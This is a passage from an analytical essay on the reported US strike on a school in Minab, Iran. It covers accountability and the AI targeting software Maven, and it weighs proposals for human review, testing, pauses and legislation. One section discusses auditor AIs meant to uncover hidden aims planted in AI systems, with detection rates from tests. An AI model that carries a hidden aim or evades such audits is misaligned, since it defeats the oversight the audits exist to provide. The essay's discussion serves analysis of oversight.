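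Most of the pressure from Congress has come from Democrats. More than 120 of them asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a possible war crime, and 46 Democratic senators asked Hegseth whether the department was following its rules for preventing such crimes, according to Kumar. The Republican senator John Kennedy apologised for the strike but called it a mistake. Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In a letter that month, about two dozen Democratic senators said nothing justified withholding an unclassified account.

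Trump has been vague about whether the public will see a report on the school strike. He said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, citing an investigation. In July he told Fox News that he would have to speak to the generals about releasing the report, and that he doubted it could be conclusive. He accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been to blame. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

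By October the Minab school report had been nearly finished for months, but Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November. The Republicans did badly in the elections, so Democrats may be able to subpoena the report in the new year if they control the relevant committees.

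Earlier inquiries suggest publication might not lead to punishment. In 2015 American forces repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military found that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but it imposed only minor discipline and said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. Kumar finds that the Pentagon has disciplined people in only a few such cases.

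### The UN's finding

The UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate on the strike in March. On 17 September its fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission said the failure to update the records and confirm the target was more than negligence. It found that the United States struck the school while "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object.

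The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the damage did not come from a missile that missed the naval base. It drew on satellite images, photographs, video and expert information, and interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters. The US government had not answered the mission's June requests for information and meetings, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

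The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The quoted passage also attributes awareness of the risk to the United States as a whole. That may be enough to support the mission's call for reparations, but a court would need evidence of what a particular person knew, because it could not convict a country's armed forces. The Pentagon's unpublished interviews are the most likely source of such evidence.

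### What the Pentagon and the companies accept

The Pentagon accepts responsibility for strikes in general, and Cooper's statement that humans always make the final decisions implies that an officer is answerable for each strike. But the Pentagon has not publicly named the officer who approved the Minab strike or announced any punishment. In September the administration had yet to concede responsibility for that strike directly, according to The Korea Times, so Rona goes too far in writing that the Pentagon "has conceded responsibility".

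Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in it. Bo's analysis partly supports the company. Military planners can choose which datasets such systems use, and Bo says the systems have functions to flag old data, so failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. However, Palantir added a function to find inconsistent intelligence only after the strike. Planners can't be at fault for not switching on a check that did not yet exist, though they could still have looked for inconsistencies themselves.

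Victims' families would struggle to test these claims in an American court. After the *Vincennes* disaster, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected their case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because American law bars suits over combat in wartime. In 1996 the United States still agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

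Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). He plausibly doesn't know, because Anthropic can't see the military's prompts. For the same reason, the company can't investigate its model's part in a strike unless the Pentagon shares the records. Bo warns that opaque software could also seriously hamper investigators.

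## Proposals for making human review effective

Most proposals for improving human review aim to catch mistakes before a strike, whereas an investigation can assign blame only after people have died. The proposals differ on what causes the mistakes. Maoz blames the opacity of the AI, while others blame a lack of testing, outdated records, haste, poorly prepared reviewers or gaps in the law.

### Measuring what a system is aiming at

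Maoz wants researchers to build tools that measure an AI system's intentions, and he wants the Pentagon to be required to test those intentions. He also proposes using "auditor" AIs that people can understand to check more capable systems that they can't.

A working tool of this kind could show the operator in Maoz's example that the plan depended on the hospital burning. It probably would not have helped protect the school in Minab, where nobody has reported a hidden aim for it to detect.

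The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests found planted behaviours 58% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in ten has a hidden aim and that a tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool also finds 58% of hidden aims, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the system has one from 10% to about 4.5%. That reduction is useful, but it is a weak basis for telling an officer that the system is safe.

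A duty to test a system's intentions would therefore need a pass mark. Testers could plant known aims in copies of the system and require the auditor to find, say, 95% of them before anyone relied on an audit that found nothing wrong. No tool in those tests would have reached 95%.

An auditor simple enough for people to follow may miss what a more complex system is doing, and a more capable auditor may be a black box too. Maoz could correctly reply that an auditor can notice a hospital next to the target without being able to plan a strike, but a map check would also reveal the hospital.

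### Testing each component against people

The LessWrong reply proposes using the existing human process as a baseline. Armed forces would measure how often that process harms civilians, and accept an AI component only if it did better at the same task, under realistic conditions and against deliberate attempts to fool it. They would publish the error rates. The reply also proposes splitting the work among small, separately tested programs, including one that estimates harm to civilians and one that only checks whether the reference data is out of date.

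Such comparisons are possible, because the Pentagon has already made one. The early version of Maven it tested would have failed the reply's test. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that this version was worse than human analysts at identifying tanks and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

Rare mistakes are much harder to test for. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a system's proposed targets are wrong, a tester would have to check 299 randomly chosen targets and find no mistakes. A system that was wrong 1% of the time would pass that test about one time in twenty (0.99^299 is just under 0.05). Showing that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes nearly 3,000 targets. Someone also has to find out what is at each site, which takes much longer for a building than for a tank in a photograph.

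The tests would have to be repeated whenever a component changed. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn declaration in June that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. So Claude was not the only language model involved in the war. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

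Beating the human baseline would not limit the number of targets either, so reviewers could still face more mistakes in total.

The check for old data is the easiest part of the proposal to implement. According to the reply, it would likely have flagged the Minab record. But CNN's sources say that commanders bypassed warnings of this kind, so they might have bypassed this one too. The software could instead block a strike on a fixed target until a named person had re-examined the site and recorded the result. The delay would do little harm when the target is a naval building, and commanders could exempt a launcher that had just fired.

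### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more open-source intelligence in targeting and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

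These changes address the failure in Minab more directly than any other proposal, but they use AI to check targeting that already relies on AI. Whether this helps depends on how many mistakes the new check finds and whether people keep looking for the ones it misses.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10 of 1,000 fixed targets have become civilian, and people reviewing the list without help find 30% of them. A good software check flags 8 of the 10, and a poor one flags 2. Analysts correctly recognise every civilian building the software flags.

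| Invented case (averages) | Civilian buildings found | Civilian buildings approved as targets |
|---|---|---|
| No software check | 3 | 7 |
| Good check, people still review the rest | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Good check, people stop reviewing the rest | 8 | 2 |
| Poor check, people still review the rest | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Poor check, people stop reviewing the rest | 2 | 8 |

On these figures, the software makes things worse only if it finds fewer mistakes than the human review it replaces. Matching that review is easy when it is poor, as it apparently was in Minab. The fear that another AI layer will make reviewers lazy is reasonable, but a good check could be worth having even if it did.

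Like a human reviewer, the software needs a source other than the target record, so the added open-source intelligence may matter more than the added AI. It would also help to hide the official label until the software has classified the building from images and public sources alone, so that a label of "naval facility" could not influence the result.

Maven still can't correct the military's official intelligence databases, according to The Yeshiva World. A flag in Maven is better placed than the analyst's 2019 note because targeting staff see it, but the false record stays in the database and can mislead anyone who uses it without Maven.

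Some defence officials and outside experts still expect bad intelligence to cause deadly mistakes. The military could measure the risk by testing Maven on records of buildings known to have changed use and counting how many it flags. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published such a test.

### A pause after civilian deaths

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy In Focus), wants Congress to impose a rule like software engineering's "error budget" on AI-assisted targeting. Under an error budget, engineers whose failures exceed an agreed level stop releasing new features until they have understood and fixed the problem. Under Hudson's rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approvals, and a public account of the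 system's role.

The rule could not have saved the children in Minab, who died on the campaign's first morning. But most of the campaign's strikes were still to come when investigators made their preliminary finding in March, and a pause then could have led to a recheck of every fixed target whose record was as old as the school's.

For that to work, the pause would have to cover the strikes as well as the software. If the military switched off Maven but kept bombing, planners would use the same old records with fewer tools for spotting errors.

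The Pentagon objects that speed wins wars. Stanley (2026), the department's AI chief, told a House committee in May that the Iran campaign was proving the value of the department's approach, and cited the reduced time needed to synchronise targeting. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage. But Defense One (2026) argued in March that the strike on the school showed Maven passing targets along faster than people could validate them.

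DiNapoli replies that the general argument from speed would count against any restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons. Hudson's rule can be defended more specifically, because it suspends only comparable missions. After Minab, it would have suspended strikes on fixed sites based on stored records, while crews could have kept hunting missile launchers.

The armed forces already accept pauses after some accidents. They grounded the V-22 Osprey aircraft for about three months after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen in November 2023. That was in peacetime, and the victims were American, so it doesn't show that commanders would accept a pause during a campaign. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended the milder step of retesting or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

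A harder problem is who decides whether the evidence is credible. Trump immediately denied responsibility for Minab, and an administration that made this decision itself could do the same next time. If an enemy's reports were enough to stop a campaign, the enemy could invent a massacre. Someone outside the chain of command who can see classified records would probably have to decide.

### Training and civilian-protection staff

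The Senate's draft defence bill would require the military to train people to question, override or disengage AI systems. A separate bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, the WARP Act, would make the Pentagon study where AI improves its staff's performance and where it harms it. Just Security notes that none of the proposals explains what effective training would look like or how it would deal with automation bias.

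Some evidence suggests that training could help. Horowitz and Kahn link knowledge of AI to better use of its advice, but they didn't train anyone, so the people who knew more may have differed in other ways.

Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, so supervisors can see how many the screeners notice. Commanders could similarly plant false targets in a reviewer's queue to measure how many the reviewer catches, provided that the system could never pass a planted target on for a strike.

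But training can't give reviewers time or information they lack. A well-trained, sceptical reviewer who looked up the Minab building in the target database would still have found it listed as a naval facility. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill on military AI would help more with this problem, because it would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs.

Restoring the civilian-protection staff would bring back people whose job is to look for schools and clinics rather than enemies. American law still requires the Pentagon to have a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Trump administration has tried to close it but needs Congress to repeal the requirement, a defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). Kelly has also proposed writing an office for civilian harm into law.

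David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects in the same article that a system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful at the pace and scale of a war with a country like China. His objection is fair for reviewing each strike as it happens, but much weaker for the no-strike lists that the centre was updating, because staff can compile those in peacetime. Once a school is on the list, planners can check any number of proposed targets against it almost instantly.

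### Meaningful human control

DiNapoli, an army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop talking about loops, because whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on which task the loop refers to. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on it if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

He would replace the phrase with "meaningful human control", which exists when a person can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. This standard would cover developing and selecting targets as well as using weapons. In 2020 the military tested three programs that show the need for it. TITAN combined data from various sources, Prometheus recognised threats and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. None of the three is a weapon system, so the directive on autonomous weapons does not govern them. Formal legal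 reviews of new weapons miss many such tools for the same reason.

People can exercise control by designing and testing a system, by operating it or by supervising it, and the less they do in one role, the more they must do in another. DiNapoli compares this to a father walking with two small children. He can let his own child walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but he may need to hold the hand of the neighbour's child.

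This standard requires less understanding than Maoz does. Operators don't need to know the code, just as a mortar crew doesn't need to know Newtonian physics, but the developers must understand how the system works. DiNapoli accepts that developers can gain this understanding through extensive testing when nobody can trace the internal computation, and he points out that Kepler understood how the planets move decades before Newton explained why.

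Critics say the standard is too vague, and DiNapoli replies that courts manage well with the equally vague "reasonable person" test. The danger is that the Pentagon would simply announce that Maven already meets the proposed standard, on the grounds that the system was tested, officers chose the targets and commanders supervised.

The Minab case suggests otherwise, because a court or inspector who applied the standard seriously could have found two problems there. Some staff misunderstood what Maven checked, and the unfinished damage assessment could not fully provide the feedback that supervision depends on. The standard is still only a scholar's proposal, and the United States has repeatedly rejected the term in international talks.

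### Congress

Few American politicians dispute that people should make the decision to kill. The disagreement is over what the person making it must be able to do. In June the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Congress to require human control by law and quoted Vice President Vance in support. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a human was already in the loop, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

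*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions. This was apparently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which explicitly included decision-support systems. The witnesses came from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, among others, and included Joe Chapa, whose essay "Please Stop Saying 'Human-In-The-Loop'" influenced DiNapoli. The commission can draw attention to a problem but can't send a bill to the floor. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions about AI targeting for lawmakers to ask defence officials.

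The annual defence bill is the most likely route to binding rules. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, is probably the compromise between the two, because it refers to a joint explanatory statement. Negotiators may have changed or dropped any provision in the earlier versions, and none is law yet.

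| Proposal | Stage reached | Would it cover software like Maven? |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, section 1524 | Passed by the House | Yes, explicitly |
| House bill, section 1502 (reporting of AI incidents and weaknesses) | Passed by the House | Apparently, as an AI system |
| Senate bill, section 1647 | Approved in committee | Yes, though much of it is written for weapons |
| Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Introduced | No, unless the software breaks one of its three bans |

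Section 1524 would close the gap that leaves Maven outside the directive on autonomous weapons by making the Pentagon extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who calls this a "big change". Clark points out that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because its members have different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its decision.

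The section lists subjects the new policy must address, including auditability, testing, training and human intervention, but the Pentagon would write the rules itself. It could therefore satisfy the section with requirements as loose as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight but worries that restrictions will stay in place after better AI has made them unnecessary.

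The Senate's section 1647 is more detailed. It covers military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and sorts systems into two tiers by how much human judgment their risk requires. It would also require a repository of failures and near misses and, according to Arms Control Today, records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records could have shown investigators what Maven displayed about the Minab school and why it recommended the site.

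However, the bill's central requirement fits Maven poorly. Commanders must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", but Maven doesn't use force itself, and an officer who can decline to click already has that power. The bill doesn't say how much time or information the officer needs, and neither it nor the other Senate proposals address the pace of strikes.

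A separate section of the Senate bill would bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Slotkin's version of that ban allows a waiver in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon's error rate is no higher than a trained operator's. That condition is the closest any of the bills comes to the LessWrong reply's human baseline, but it would not apply to decision support.

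Kelly voted against the Senate bill in June despite its AI provisions. He objected to its $1.15 trillion cost and to giving the administration "another blank check" after Trump went to war with Iran in defiance of Congress, according to Small Wars Journal.

### The United Nations

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the UN debate through a briefing paper for a 2014 meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Countries still had not agreed on a definition when DiNapoli's article appeared in 2026. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed a definition that requires enough time to deliberate about the target and a way to abort the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security proposed one that doesn't require an ability to intervene, so it would allow many existing missiles.

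The requirement for time to deliberate would address the haste before the first day of the Iran war if it applied to target lists. But these talks concern weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and DiNapoli notes that international discussions have paid little attention to software that recommends targets to people. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not cover Maven.

The UN also addressed military AI more broadly in a December 2024 General Assembly resolution. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) has a similarly broad scope and draws on the group's research into the digital tools Israel used in Gaza. This broader work could cover decision support, but General Assembly resolutions don't bind the countries that vote for them.
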